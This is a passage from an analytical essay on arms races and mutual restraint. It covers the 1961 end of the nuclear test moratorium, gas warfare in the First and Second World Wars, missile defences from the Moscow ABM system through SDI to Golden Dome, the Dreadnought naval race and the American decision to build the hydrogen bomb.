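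American intelligence ranked the Soviet motives differently on the same day. CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) gave weight to growing technical needs, above all for work on missile defence, and to the wish to intimidate the West over Berlin. It dated the decision to late July, after months of preparation at the test sites. According to AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Khrushchev told his scientists in July that testing would resume, at a Kremlin meeting where only the physicist Andrei Sakharov openly objected.

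The CIA's estimate is evidence against the idea that a state breaches because it expects its rival to. Its analysts thought Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume testing earlier in 1961 and would have welcomed it, since the United States would have taken the blame. By July or August an early American test looked unlikely, and the Soviet leaders went ahead anyway. If that is right, fear of being second explains the Soviet preparations better than it explains the breach. Moscow more likely resumed testing because tests had become more valuable to it.

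The White House issued a statement about two hours after the Soviet broadcast, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and called its negotiator home from Geneva. On 5 September, Kennedy (1961) said in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* that his government had "no other choice". The United States resumed testing on 15 September.

Some American testing might have happened even without the Soviet breach. The Pentagon and the weapons laboratories were pressing for it, and on 8 August the White House had asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a standby plan, according to the State Department's *August 1961* list of documents. But the breach plainly decided the timing of the underground tests. It was probably also why the United States resumed atmospheric testing, which Kennedy put off until April 1962. An article in Time's *The Atom*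 section traced that choice to a scientific panel's finding that some 50 Soviet tests had brought the Soviet Union close to the United States in many areas, so the size of the Soviet gain, as well as the breach itself, shaped the American response.

After the moratorium ended, the two sides restored only part of it. NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Issue* reports that in April 1962 the American delegate Arthur Dean refused to rely on another "paper pledge", because a motive strong enough to break one promise could also lead to secret tests under a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. In August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because they could not agree on inspections. Permanent retaliation would have ruled out even this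 partial ban, while tit for tat would have restored the whole moratorium once both sides stopped testing. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers to go on developing weapons by making underground tests routine.

### Chlorine at Ypres and after

Restraint over poison gas broke down in the First World War and did not recover. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine over the Allied lines. An international declaration of 1899 had banned projectiles made to spread asphyxiating gas, but Germany maintained that a cylinder was not a projectile. Both sides had already tried irritants on a small scale, so the limit on gas was unclear even before anyone released a lethal cloud.

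Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, a German commander, predicted in his diary before the attack that the enemy would adopt gas if it worked, and that the prevailing west wind would then favour the enemy far more often. In the game's terms, he expected the gain from being the only side to breach to be brief. But Germany had Europe's strongest chemical industry, so it could hope for a long lead.

The Allies first offset the weapon with improvised masks, which reached the troops within weeks. Britain took longer to match it, releasing chlorine at Loos on 25 September 1915, five months after Ypres. In places the gas drifted back over British troops. Britain had no such weapon ready in April, so the attack at Loos was a reaction rather than an existing plan brought forward.

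Each new chemical agent renewed the competition. Germany released phosgene, which is deadlier than chlorine, in December 1915. France was firing phosgene shells about two months later, and Britain used it in clouds by June 1916. French chemists had been developing the gas independently, so France's use of it was not only a response to Germany's. The Allies took much longer to match mustard gas, which blisters skin and gets past a mask, largely because it was hard to manufacture in quantity. Germany introduced it in July 1917. France first used its own 11 months later, in June 1918, and Britain after 14 months, in September.

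How long a rival took to respond in kind therefore depended on how quickly its factories could produce the gas. A state that expected to have a new gas to itself for a year had more reason to use it than one that expected a response within weeks. Because of these delays, a historian who looked only at the three months after July 1917 would wrongly conclude that mustard gas provoked no matching response.

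### Why gas stayed out of the next war

Britain and Germany both had stocks of poison gas when they went to war again in 1939. Neither used it against the other, but both abandoned their limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro set out to explain the difference.

| Type of warfare | Rule before the war | What the armed forces favoured | What happened |
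|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | A 1936 protocol required submarines to see passengers and crew to safety first | The German navy saw the submarine as a weapon against trade, while the Royal Navy put its battle fleet first | Germany dropped its limits in stages from September 1939, and Britain began to follow in April 1940 |
| Bombing of cities | No agreed rules specific to air attack | The Royal Air Force wanted to strike the enemy's homeland, while the German air force mainly prepared to support armies | Britain began bombing industry in the Ruhr in May 1940, and both sides were soon hitting cities |
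| Poison gas | The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned its use | Neither army had much enthusiasm for it | Neither side used it |

Legal rules predict this pattern badly, since the detailed submarine rules collapsed almost at once. Legro argues that military culture, an armed service's beliefs about how to fight, predicts it better than the rules or the strategic situation. A service built around a prohibited form of war plans for it and presses political leaders to allow it. Leaders who want to use a weapon their service dislikes find little ready, because the service has neglected it.

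Accidents in the Second World War show how a military service's readiness to escalate could change the effect of a false alarm. On the first day of Britain's war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* against orders, and the British government took this as the start of unrestricted submarine warfare. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed central London, apparently by mistake, and British bombers attacked Berlin the next night. In December 1943 a German raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship loaded with mustard gas. The gas killed Allied servicemen and Italian civilians, but gas warfare did not follow. All three incidents risked escalation, but only the first two contributed to it, and in both cases at least one service was already prepared to escalate.

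The main difficulty with Legro's argument is that fear of retaliation also explains the restraint over gas. When Churchill asked his military chiefs in July 1944 to study the use of gas against Germany, they advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate. Legro can answer that both sides also feared reprisals for bombing, yet bombing went ahead. Still, his six cases, covering three types of warfare in two countries, are too few to separate the effects of culture from those of fear with much confidence. There is also a risk of inferring a service's culture from the same behavior it is meant to explain, which Legro tried to avoid by examining doctrine and planning from before the war. His argument does expose a gap in the repeated game, which takes payoffs such as 5 and 3 as given, although they depend partly on what soldiers and sailors think a weapon is good for.

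### Nuclear testing in 2025 and 2026

The present pause in nuclear testing is again mostly voluntary. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, partly because the United States signed but did not ratify it. The United States last tested in 1992 and the Soviet Union in 1990, and Russia has not tested since. North Korea carried out the most recent test by any country, in September 2017. In January 2026 the pause became the longest period without a nuclear explosion since 1945, according to *Good news*, Lendon's (2026) report for CNN.

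The statements that now threaten restraint on nuclear testing began before any side admitted to a test. Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023. According to TRT World's *Russia and China alarmed by US resumption of nuclear testing*, President Putin announced a trial of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, in late October 2025, and President Trump said a day later that he had ordered American nuclear tests "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes. But the Poseidon trial tested a vehicle and involved no nuclear explosion, and it was unclear whether Trump meant explosive tests. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that he had addressed the order to the Pentagon, although the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that his colleagues' later statements did not settle the matter.

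Russia replied within a week. On 5 November, Putin publicly asked officials for proposals on whether to begin preparing for tests, though Lendon describes his instruction as an order to begin. So an ambiguous announcement had already drawn a response from Russia, much as a false alarm does in tit for tat.

In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, gave Washington's announcement a narrower meaning, saying that the United States was ready to match alleged secret low-yield tests by China and Russia (Tandon 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). He cited a magnitude 2.75 event near China's test site on 22 June 2020, which he said was almost certainly an explosion muffled by a large underground cavity. China called the accusation "outright lies". The test ban treaty's monitoring body had detected nothing consistent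 with a nuclear test, but it can only detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no conclusive evidence either way in satellite images.

If Yeaw is right, China breached first and an American low-yield test would be tit for tat. If he is wrong, the same test would be the first breach by any of the three powers, and China and Russia would have grounds to respond. Nobody outside the governments can tell from the public evidence whether he is right. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes how the United States tried to reduce that uncertainty with a conventional explosives experiment meant to help it recognise muffled nuclear tests.

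The United States also has an unusual amount to lose if others follow. It has conducted 1,030 nuclear tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and Russia and 45 by China. Experts quoted in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected other countries to resume testing if the United States did, which would give them a chance to catch up in knowledge. When Khrushchev complained about parity in 1961, the Soviet Union had conducted fewer tests than the United States. A state in that position can gain more from a general return to testing than from the moratorium. In September 2026, Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) still described the moratorium as in question but not yet over.

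### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, ended on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections. Russia weakened it first. In February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits, and the United States withheld data in response. The treaty expired on schedule after the one extension it permitted, so neither side broke it by letting it lapse.

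Russia proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to New START's central limits for one more year. Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China. Six months after the treaty expired, a source quoted in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) said there was no dialogue at all. Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the failure to extend the treaty on American plans to exploit a capacity for rapid nuclear expansion, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). He is an interested party making a claim about American motives, and there is a separate rationale for including China, since a limit on two states does not restrict the growth of a third state's arsenal.

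Two days after New START expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) noted a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months, even though a known end date should have led both sides to abandon restraint early. One explanation, from the repeated game, is that the rivalry continued after the treaty ended, so either side could still answer a build-up. Loading warheads onto missiles also takes time, so a few quiet months reveal little about either side's intentions.

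Krivolapov (2025), in *U.S. Homeland Missile Defense, Great Power Competition, and Arms Control*, argues that parallel unilateral limits are the only limits possible while the United States and Russia are so hostile to each other. His example was Russia's 2019 promise not to deploy intermediate-range missiles as long as the United States did not. Moscow dropped that promise in August 2025, soon after he wrote. Russia's offer on New START would have continued the limits without restoring inspections, the same weakness that Dean found in the moratorium.

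By October 2026 the Kremlin was calling for urgent talks and insisting that they cover British and French weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. Trump said he was willing to discuss disarmament with Putin and President Xi of China. In November, Blinova (2026) reported for Sputnik in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* that the three leaders had met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, a much weaker commitment than a cap on warheads.

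## What missile defences provoked, 1966 to 2026

In 1967 McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences were dangerous. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote Kosygin's reply that such a system "is intended not for killing people but for saving human lives". Within five years his government signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Governments have argued ever since about whether these systems provoke rivals, and archives now show what some of the rivals did.

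### How a shield can help an attacker

A defence too weak to stop a full attack may still stop the missiles that survive a first strike. Suppose a state has 300 single-warhead missiles and its rival can intercept 40 warheads. If the state fires everything, 260 warheads arrive and the defence hardly matters. But if the rival strikes first and destroys nine-tenths of the missiles on the ground, only 30 are left, and the defence can stop them all.

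Officials in Washington reasoned this way about both sides. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* quotes an American intelligence estimate from the early 1980s that Soviet leaders would not trust their defences against a full American attack but would value them against a "degraded" one. In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird called the planned defence of American cities "potentially provocative", telling senators that it could look like a way of stopping Soviet missiles that had survived an American surprise attack.

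The threatened state can restore its position by adding warheads or decoys. With three warheads on each missile, the 30 surviving missiles carry 90, of which 50 get through. If each surviving missile instead releases one warhead and four decoys that look the same, the defence faces 150 objects. Its 40 interceptors will hit about 8 real warheads on average, and about 22 will get through. To be sure of stopping every warhead again, the defender would need 50 more interceptors against the added warheads, or 110 more against the decoys.

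Decoys are usually cheaper than extra warheads, but they may fail if the defence is better than expected. Manteuffel, in *An enigma behind the curtain*, explains that outnumbering the interceptors was the only method American planners could fully rely on. If Moscow had 100 interceptors, at least 50 of 150 warheads would get through. But a missile with three accurate warheads might also destroy three enemy missiles in their silos, so a state that adds warheads to defeat a defence may look as if it is preparing a first strike.

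### The Moscow and Tallinn systems

The United States reacted to Soviet missile defences before any were in service. In April 1960 an American spy plane photographed large tracking radars at a Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In July 1964 a satellite photographed a new type of missile site near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, and another near Cherepovets, between Leningrad and Moscow. Neither site had missiles yet. That November the Soviet army paraded a large missile, known in the West as Galosh, which the announcer said could intercept ballistic missiles "at great distances".

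In the same month, Washington decided to deploy multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. According to Manteuffel, many in the armed forces had resisted MIRVs because they saw them as merely a way to save money. If the country needed 200 warheads, it could put ten on each of 20 missiles, but an enemy could destroy 20 missiles far more easily than 200. A Soviet missile defence changed this argument, because the United States would now keep all 200 missiles and arm them with 2,000 warheads.

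American agencies disagreed for years about the Tallinn sites. By late 1965 the CIA thought the sites had little or no capability against ballistic missiles, while the intelligence chiefs of the Army, the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the sites were mainly for missile defence. In February 1966 CIA analysts thought they saw a missile of the Tallinn type with three boosters and no wings, a design that suited missile defence. The following year they realised that a shadow and an unusual camera angle had misled them. The missile had wings, which work only in the atmosphere, so its main targets were aircraft.

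The head of Air Force intelligence still maintained that the system could defend a wide area against ballistic missiles, because the United States had not identified all the Soviet radar signals it had detected. The Soviet Union eventually deployed the system at more than 100 locations, each with at least 18 launchers. If the missiles had worked against warheads, the United States would have faced at least 1,800 interceptors.

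The real defence, around Moscow, was much smaller. In 1965 American intelligence agencies estimated in *NIE 11-3-65* that the Soviet Union could defend 20 to 30 areas by 1975. The Soviet Union planned 128 launchers around Moscow and built 64. Even so, an American war plan that took effect on 1 January 1968 assigned more than 100 Minuteman missiles, about a tenth of the land-based force, to destroying the Moscow and Tallinn systems. Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Robert Norris, who reconstructed the plan for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2004), estimated that it assigned about eight warheads to each launch site, though a couple would have been enough to destroy one. The planners apparently expected the defences to stop many of the others.

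Britain also decided in 1972 to build Chevaline, a new front end for its submarine missiles, with decoys and hardened warheads to get past the Moscow system. It entered service in 1982. According to a 1985 document translated in *Very modest expectations* (2012), Soviet officials thought that even the improved Moscow system would intercept only one or two ballistic missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* cites a Pentagon official who told Congress in 1987 that a small number of Minuteman missiles with good decoys could penetrate it. The size of the American and British response therefore reflected what the defence might become more than what it could do.

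The Soviet defences do not entirely explain MIRVs, which also allowed the United States to cover more targets at a lower cost per warhead. The best evidence for these other motives is that the United States kept deploying MIRVs after the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 removed the threat of a nationwide Soviet defence. The treaty limited each side to two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and the two governments cut this to one site in 1974. The United States had begun to deploy MIRVs on land-based missiles in 1970, and it continued until it had about 2,200 warheads on those missiles in the mid-1970s. The misreading of Tallinn probably made the MIRV programme larger and earlier, as Manteuffel argues, but by the 1970s the programme no longer depended on it.

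### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan announced research into defences that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight, partly from space. Critics predicted that the programme, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), would start a new arms race. Many supporters later credited it with defeating the Soviet Union, although it never led to a deployment.

Podvig tested both claims against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defence industry to the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee. The Soviet government protested at once but took few other new steps until 15 July 1985, when it approved two large research programmes, one on ground-based defences and one on weapons in space. It wanted the technology ready by 1995 but did not commit to deploying anything. Many of the projects were older than SDI, so the programmes were less of an attempt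 to match it than their scale suggested.

| Soviet project | When it began | What happened after Reagan's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Skif, an anti-satellite laser in orbit | 1976 | The government sped it up in 1984 and 1985. A test craft failed to reach orbit in May 1987, and work stopped by that September |
| A-135, the improved Moscow defence | Approved in 1978 | It became part of the 1985 programme, lost priority in 1987 and entered trial service in 1989 |
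| Kontakt, an anti-satellite missile carried by a fighter aircraft | November 1984 | It answered a similar American weapon that was not part of SDI, and never reached flight tests |
| Naryad-V, an anti-satellite interceptor launched from a missile silo | 1985 | It made one test flight, in November 1990 |
| Albatros, a missile with a gliding warhead | 1987 | The government cancelled the missile in 1989, but the glider flew twice in 1990 |

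Even the decision to speed up Skif may have had little to do with Reagan. Podvig found no direct evidence of a link and thinks the more likely reason was that the heavy rocket meant to launch Skif was nearly ready. Soviet industry had its own reasons to present old work as a response to SDI. It put nearly every space project, including the Mir space station, into the 1985 programme, probably to get more reliable funding.

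The Soviet response changed after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days later the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American defence, and in July 1987 officials presented a set of mostly cheap countermeasures. Missiles could burn their fuel faster, leaving less time to hit them, or spin so that a laser would not heat one spot for long. Engineers also studied a missile that would split into several upper stages early in its flight. Other projects were for attacking the American satellites.

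Most of these were contingency plans for use if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. The few that reached flight tests, including Albatros and Naryad-V, were among the cheaper options. Podvig argues that the plans helped Soviet leaders accept arms reductions, because the leaders no longer needed to stop SDI first. Countermeasures were cheap enough that the Soviet Union could wait to see whether it needed them.

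Trachtenberg and colleagues, in a study published by the National Institute for Public Policy, agree that Soviet programmes largely predated SDI. They also write that SDI was a powerful impetus towards reform and the eventual end of the Soviet Union. Both claims can hold only if SDI affected Soviet politics without affecting Soviet weapons programmes, and the archive gives little support for that. Podvig found no sign that the Soviet response to SDI measurably strained the economy. Arguments for moving money to civilian uses became prominent only around 1988, after the main decisions on SDI.

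### Leaving the ABM Treaty

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. He said the country needed protection from terrorists and "rogue states". The Pentagon began placing interceptors in Alaska and California in 2004 and now has 44. Acton (2021), in *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, notes that the treaty would have allowed up to 100 in North Dakota, which he thinks would have worked about as well against North Korea.

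Russia's first countermeasure was to abandon the START II treaty of 1993, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The Russian parliament had approved the treaty in 2000 on condition that the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty. The day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. Trachtenberg and colleagues cite a description of this step as "largely symbolic", because START II had never entered into force. But Russia kept its old multiple-warhead missiles and later deployed a new one, the Yars, which START II would have prohibited.

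Russia had announced its condition two years in advance, so this is better evidence of a reaction than a complaint made afterwards. It still doesn't prove that Russia would otherwise have given up these missiles. START II was unpopular in Moscow, where parliament had taken seven years to approve it, and multiple warheads were a cheap way to keep a large force as Soviet missiles aged. The American withdrawal may have given Russia a convenient way out of the treaty.

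Acton places more weight on the weapons that President Putin unveiled in March 2018. They included an intercontinental glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Putin presented them as a response to the withdrawal. Acton dates Russia's first test of the glider to about 2004, two years after the treaty ended, and thinks this history appears to support Putin. But Podvig's account shows that the glider came from the Albatros project, which began in 1987 and held a flight test in 1990, until the Soviet collapse interrupted it. The withdrawal therefore cannot explain why the glider was invented, but it may explain why Russia resumed work on it. In a later article quoted by Trachtenberg and colleagues, Podvig says the American programme was responsible for several Russian projects "initiated or resumed" after 2002.

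American interceptors could not have stopped Russia from retaliating. If a first strike destroyed nine-tenths of the 1,550 strategic warheads that New START allowed Russia, 155 would survive, and 111 would get through even if each of the 44 interceptors destroyed one. Russian planners must have been preparing for a much larger future defence. The ABM Treaty had limited that danger by prohibiting the basis for a nationwide defence, so Russia would have had years of warning. Without the treaty, Russia had to guess what defences the United States might build in the time it took to develop a new Russian missile.

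### China's nuclear expansion

The same 44 interceptors mattered much more to China, which had only about 20 missiles able to reach the continental United States in 2002. If an American first strike had destroyed half of them, about ten would have been left, few enough for the interceptors to stop if the system worked. By Jervis's reasoning, China had more to lose than Russia by doing nothing.

China has since changed its forces in ways that would help them get past a missile defence. Acton notes that China has put multiple warheads on some missiles, and that in 2021 it twice tested a glider released from orbit. Such a weapon can approach from the south, avoiding interceptors in Alaska. Civilian researchers also found about 300 new missile silos in satellite images that year. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024.

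The Institute's evidence that China would have built up its nuclear forces anyway is weaker than it looks. Trachtenberg and colleagues cite a conclusion reached in 2000 that China's modernisation had begun more than a decade earlier and was probably not a direct response to American missile defence plans. That is good evidence about the mobile missiles China was developing in the 1980s and 1990s, but little evidence about why its stockpile tripled 20 years later. The delay is also a problem for Acton's argument, because if the withdrawal of 2002 was the main cause, China waited a long time to build most of the warheads.

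In a 2023 study in International Security, M. Taylor Fravel, Henrik Stålhane Hiim and Magnus Langset Trøan looked for the reasons in Chinese-language military and technical writings. The Chinese strategists they read were worried about American missile defences, but also about accurate conventional weapons that could destroy Chinese missiles. They also feared that Washington was becoming more willing to use nuclear weapons in a limited way. Missile defence makes both of these dangers worse because it could stop the Chinese missiles that survived an attack, so its separate effect is hard to measure.

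These writings are better evidence than official statements because their authors were mostly discussing technical problems with one another. But these authors did not decide how many silos to build, and the leadership's deliberations remain secret. Chinese censors are also unlikely to object to work that blames the United States. President Xi may also have wanted a larger arsenal for prestige, or to discourage American intervention in a war over Taiwan, and he had far more money to spend than his predecessors. American missile defence was probably one cause of the expansion, but the available evidence cannot show how large the arsenal would have been without it.

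### Acton and the Institute

Acton concludes that American defences have fuelled arms races with Russia and China. In *Missile Defense Reckoning is Coming*, Dodge (2020) sets out the Institute's opposite view, that American defences did not start arms races and American restraint did not stop rivals from building. She and her colleagues cite two periods as evidence. After the ABM Treaty limited defences in 1972, the total Soviet nuclear stockpile grew from about 15,000 weapons to more than 40,000 by the mid-1980s. After the United States left the treaty, Russia's arsenal shrank, and both countries agreed in the Moscow Treaty of 2002 to reduce their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200.

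These figures refute the simple prediction that rivals build when the United States deploys a defence and stop when it holds back. They are less useful as evidence of what the rivals would have done otherwise. Trachtenberg and colleagues themselves attribute the fall in Russia's arsenal after the Soviet collapse to ageing missiles, a weak economy and the loss of factories to newly independent states. If Russia could not afford to keep its weapons, the decline does not show that the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty had no effect. Russia might have cut further, or kept fewer multiple-warhead missiles, if the treaty had survived.

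The Soviet build-up after 1972 has a similar problem. The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed missile in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). That missile must have been in development before the treaty. The United States had also restrained only its defences and was still adding warheads. Both sides did accept limits on missile defences, and the Soviet Union kept to 100 interceptors around Moscow, although it broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk.

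Dodge also cites a senior Soviet military official's view that the treaty appeared to have let Moscow have considerably more offensive weapons than it would otherwise have had. An analyst she quotes attributes this to the treaty sparing the Soviet Union an expensive competition in defences, which freed resources for missiles. If they were right, American restraint had a large effect, though the opposite of the one its supporters wanted. This would support Dodge's case against the treaty, but it would also contradict the idea that Soviet planners ignored what the United States did.

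The starting dates of the programmes weaken both sides' arguments. They rule out Acton's use of the 2004 glider test as evidence that the weapon was new, and SDI as the origin of most of the Soviet projects of 1985. But a programme that predates a deployment can still be expanded, accelerated or revived because of it. The 1960s are also a problem for the Institute's argument, because the United States reacted then. Kristensen, McKinzie and Norris noted that the Bush administration expected Russia and China not to respond to a small defence, although a Soviet defence of similar size had led American planners to assign more than 100 missiles to destroy it.

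Officials' explanations are poor evidence on either side. Naming a foreign threat can win money for a programme, as Soviet industry found in 1985, and it shifts the blame for the cost. American services had similar interests. After the 1967 dispute over Tallinn, a CIA officer wrote an internal memo on how much outside agendas had shaped each agency's position. Putin's accounts have changed with his needs. In December 2001, when he wanted good relations and a new arms treaty, he said the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty did not threaten Russia's security. In 2018 he blamed it for Russia's new weapons. Dodge treats the first statement as sincere and the later complaints as politically expedient, but both were useful to him when he made them.

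Supporters of missile defences have the opposite incentive, to deny that rivals will react. In 2001 Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that Russia had no reason to spend money overcoming American defences and that China would modernise whether or not the United States built them. He was defending the policy, and he could not have known what China would do 20 years later.

### Golden Dome

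For two decades American governments said their homeland defences were meant to stop small attacks by states such as North Korea. President Trump dropped this limit in January 2025, when he ordered a system, later named Golden Dome, to protect the country from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The plan includes interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles soon after launch. In May 2025 he said the system would cost about $175 billion and be working before the end of his term. Earlier that month, the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the orbiting interceptors alone could cost up to $542 billion over 20 years.

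Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so only a few are near a given launch site at any moment. If one in every thousand is within reach, the United States would need another thousand in orbit to stop one more missile launched from the same place at the same time. A rival could therefore offset the system by building more missiles, or by destroying enough interceptors to open a gap. The Soviet plans of 1987 included anti-satellite weapons and faster-burning rockets, and both would also be useful against Golden Dome.

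Russia and China objected early to Golden Dome, calling it deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. When Putin offered that September to keep to New START's limits for another year, he warned that American preparations to put interceptors in space could undo the offer. His warning tied a specific Russian concession to Golden Dome, as the Russian parliament had tied START II to the ABM Treaty. Washington never accepted the offer, so the condition was never tested.

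The weapons the two countries displayed in the following months are much weaker evidence of a reaction. China paraded several new long-range missiles in September 2025, and in October Russia announced trials of the nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo that Putin had unveiled in 2018. None of these could have been started in response to the January 2025 order. A long-range missile usually takes about a decade to develop, and even Albatros, which drew on existing technology, took three years to reach its first flight test.

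Russia could respond sooner by loading more warheads onto its existing missiles, which no treaty forbids now that New START has ended. If it does, its government could cite either Golden Dome or the end of the treaty as the reason, and outsiders would need Russian planning documents to tell which mattered more.

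## Battleships, hydrogen bombs and missiles in Europe

Rivals mostly answered missile defences by looking for cheap ways past them. When a new weapon has no cheap counter, a rival that wants to respond usually has to acquire the same weapon. After Britain built HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany built similar battleships, but it fell behind and turned back to its army. Both superpowers built hydrogen bombs and kept them. When the Soviet Union aimed SS-20 missiles at Western Europe, NATO deployed missiles of its own, which it eventually gave up in return for the Soviet Union giving up the SS-20s.

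### HMS Dreadnought and the German navy

Earlier battleships carried both large and medium guns. *Dreadnought*, launched in February 1906, had ten 12-inch guns and could steam at about 21 knots. The reference book *Jane's Fighting Ships* rated it equal to two or three ordinary battleships.

A much more powerful type of battleship most threatens the lead of the navy with the most old ones. Suppose one navy has 40 old battleships and its rival has 20. The rival needs 20 more old ones to draw level, but only seven of the new type if each is worth three old ones. Britain had the largest fleet in the world, so it had the most to lose. According to the History Learning Site, Britain had launched eight dreadnought battleships by the end of 1909 and Germany seven, although Britain was further ahead in battlecruisers, which were faster and had thinner armour.

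The British admirals who wanted *Dreadnought* thought other navies would soon build similar ships anyway. The United States Congress had authorised two in March 1905, and Japan had started one that May, five months before work on *Dreadnought* officially began. If existing battleships were about to lose their value, Britain gave up little by going first. Its shipyards could also build faster than Germany's.

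Germany's naval expansion began before *Dreadnought*. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) dates it to the navy laws of 1898 and 1900, through which Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz hoped to build two large warships for every three British ones and so force Britain to treat Germany as an equal. Tirpitz heard about the new British design early in 1905 and by that autumn had decided to match it, before *Dreadnought* was afloat. The navy law of 1906 kept to three large ships a year but switched to the new types and raised planned spending by about 35 per cent. *Dreadnought* therefore changed the type and cost of Germany's ships more than their number.

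Britain's response to the German law of 1908 was the clearest reaction in the race. The law increased Germany's building rate to four ships a year for four years. In December 1907 the Admiralty had proposed to start only one dreadnought and one armoured cruiser the following year. A year later it wanted at least six dreadnoughts. The government agreed in 1909 to build four and to add four more if necessary, and it eventually built all eight. This is better evidence than a build-up alone, because the Admiralty's earlier proposal shows what Britain had intended to do before the German law. However, part of the increase was based on a mistaken report by the British naval attaché in Berlin that Germany was secretly building an extra battleship. In fact, a shipyard in Danzig had asked for an early contract to avoid laying off workers.

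Germany could not keep up with the British response. Britain's Liberal government introduced new taxes to pay for ships and welfare reforms, and accepted a constitutional crisis with the House of Lords to pass them. The German government struggled to raise taxes, and its debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908. It also had to pay for the largest army in Western and Central Europe while Russia was rebuilding its own. From 1912 Germany gave the army priority. It passed one more navy law that year but was no longer seriously trying to catch up, though 1914-1918-online notes that its admirals were slow to admit this.

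When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26, only four short of the 30 that Tirpitz's ratio required. But Britain had brought most of its fleet home from distant stations to face the German fleet, so Tirpitz's ships never gave Germany the diplomatic leverage he had wanted.

Historians still disagree about how much of this was a race. Many specialists on the Royal Navy now play down the German threat, because fear of France and Russia shaped British building until after 1906 and Britain kept planning for a worldwide empire. Their argument is strongest for the years before 1908, but it explains less well why the Admiralty went from two ships to eight.

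### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with the "Super", a bomb in which an atomic explosion would ignite a much larger fusion reaction. That October, the General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, considered the idea for the US Atomic Energy Commission. It thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members present opposed making that effort.

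They objected that the bomb had no upper limit to its power and could be used only to kill civilians on a vast scale. They also argued that the United States did not need it, because if the Soviet Union used such a bomb, American reprisals with ordinary atomic bombs would be "comparably effective". In Jervis's terms, the committee thought the stakes of coming second were low.

Six members wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge, and thought that outsiders could very probably detect a test even without inspectors. The committee had also concluded that only exploding a design could confirm that it worked. A pledge not to test would therefore have come close to a ban on the weapon.

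Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, took the opposite view. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), he warned that if the United States gave up the hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union might end up as its only owner. He pointed out that people had also called the atomic bomb uniquely destructive before it existed, and the United States had built it anyway. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work would continue. According to an official who was present, he had asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

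| Date | Country | Test |
|---|---|---|
| May 1951 | United States | "George", an experiment that ignited a small amount of fusion fuel |
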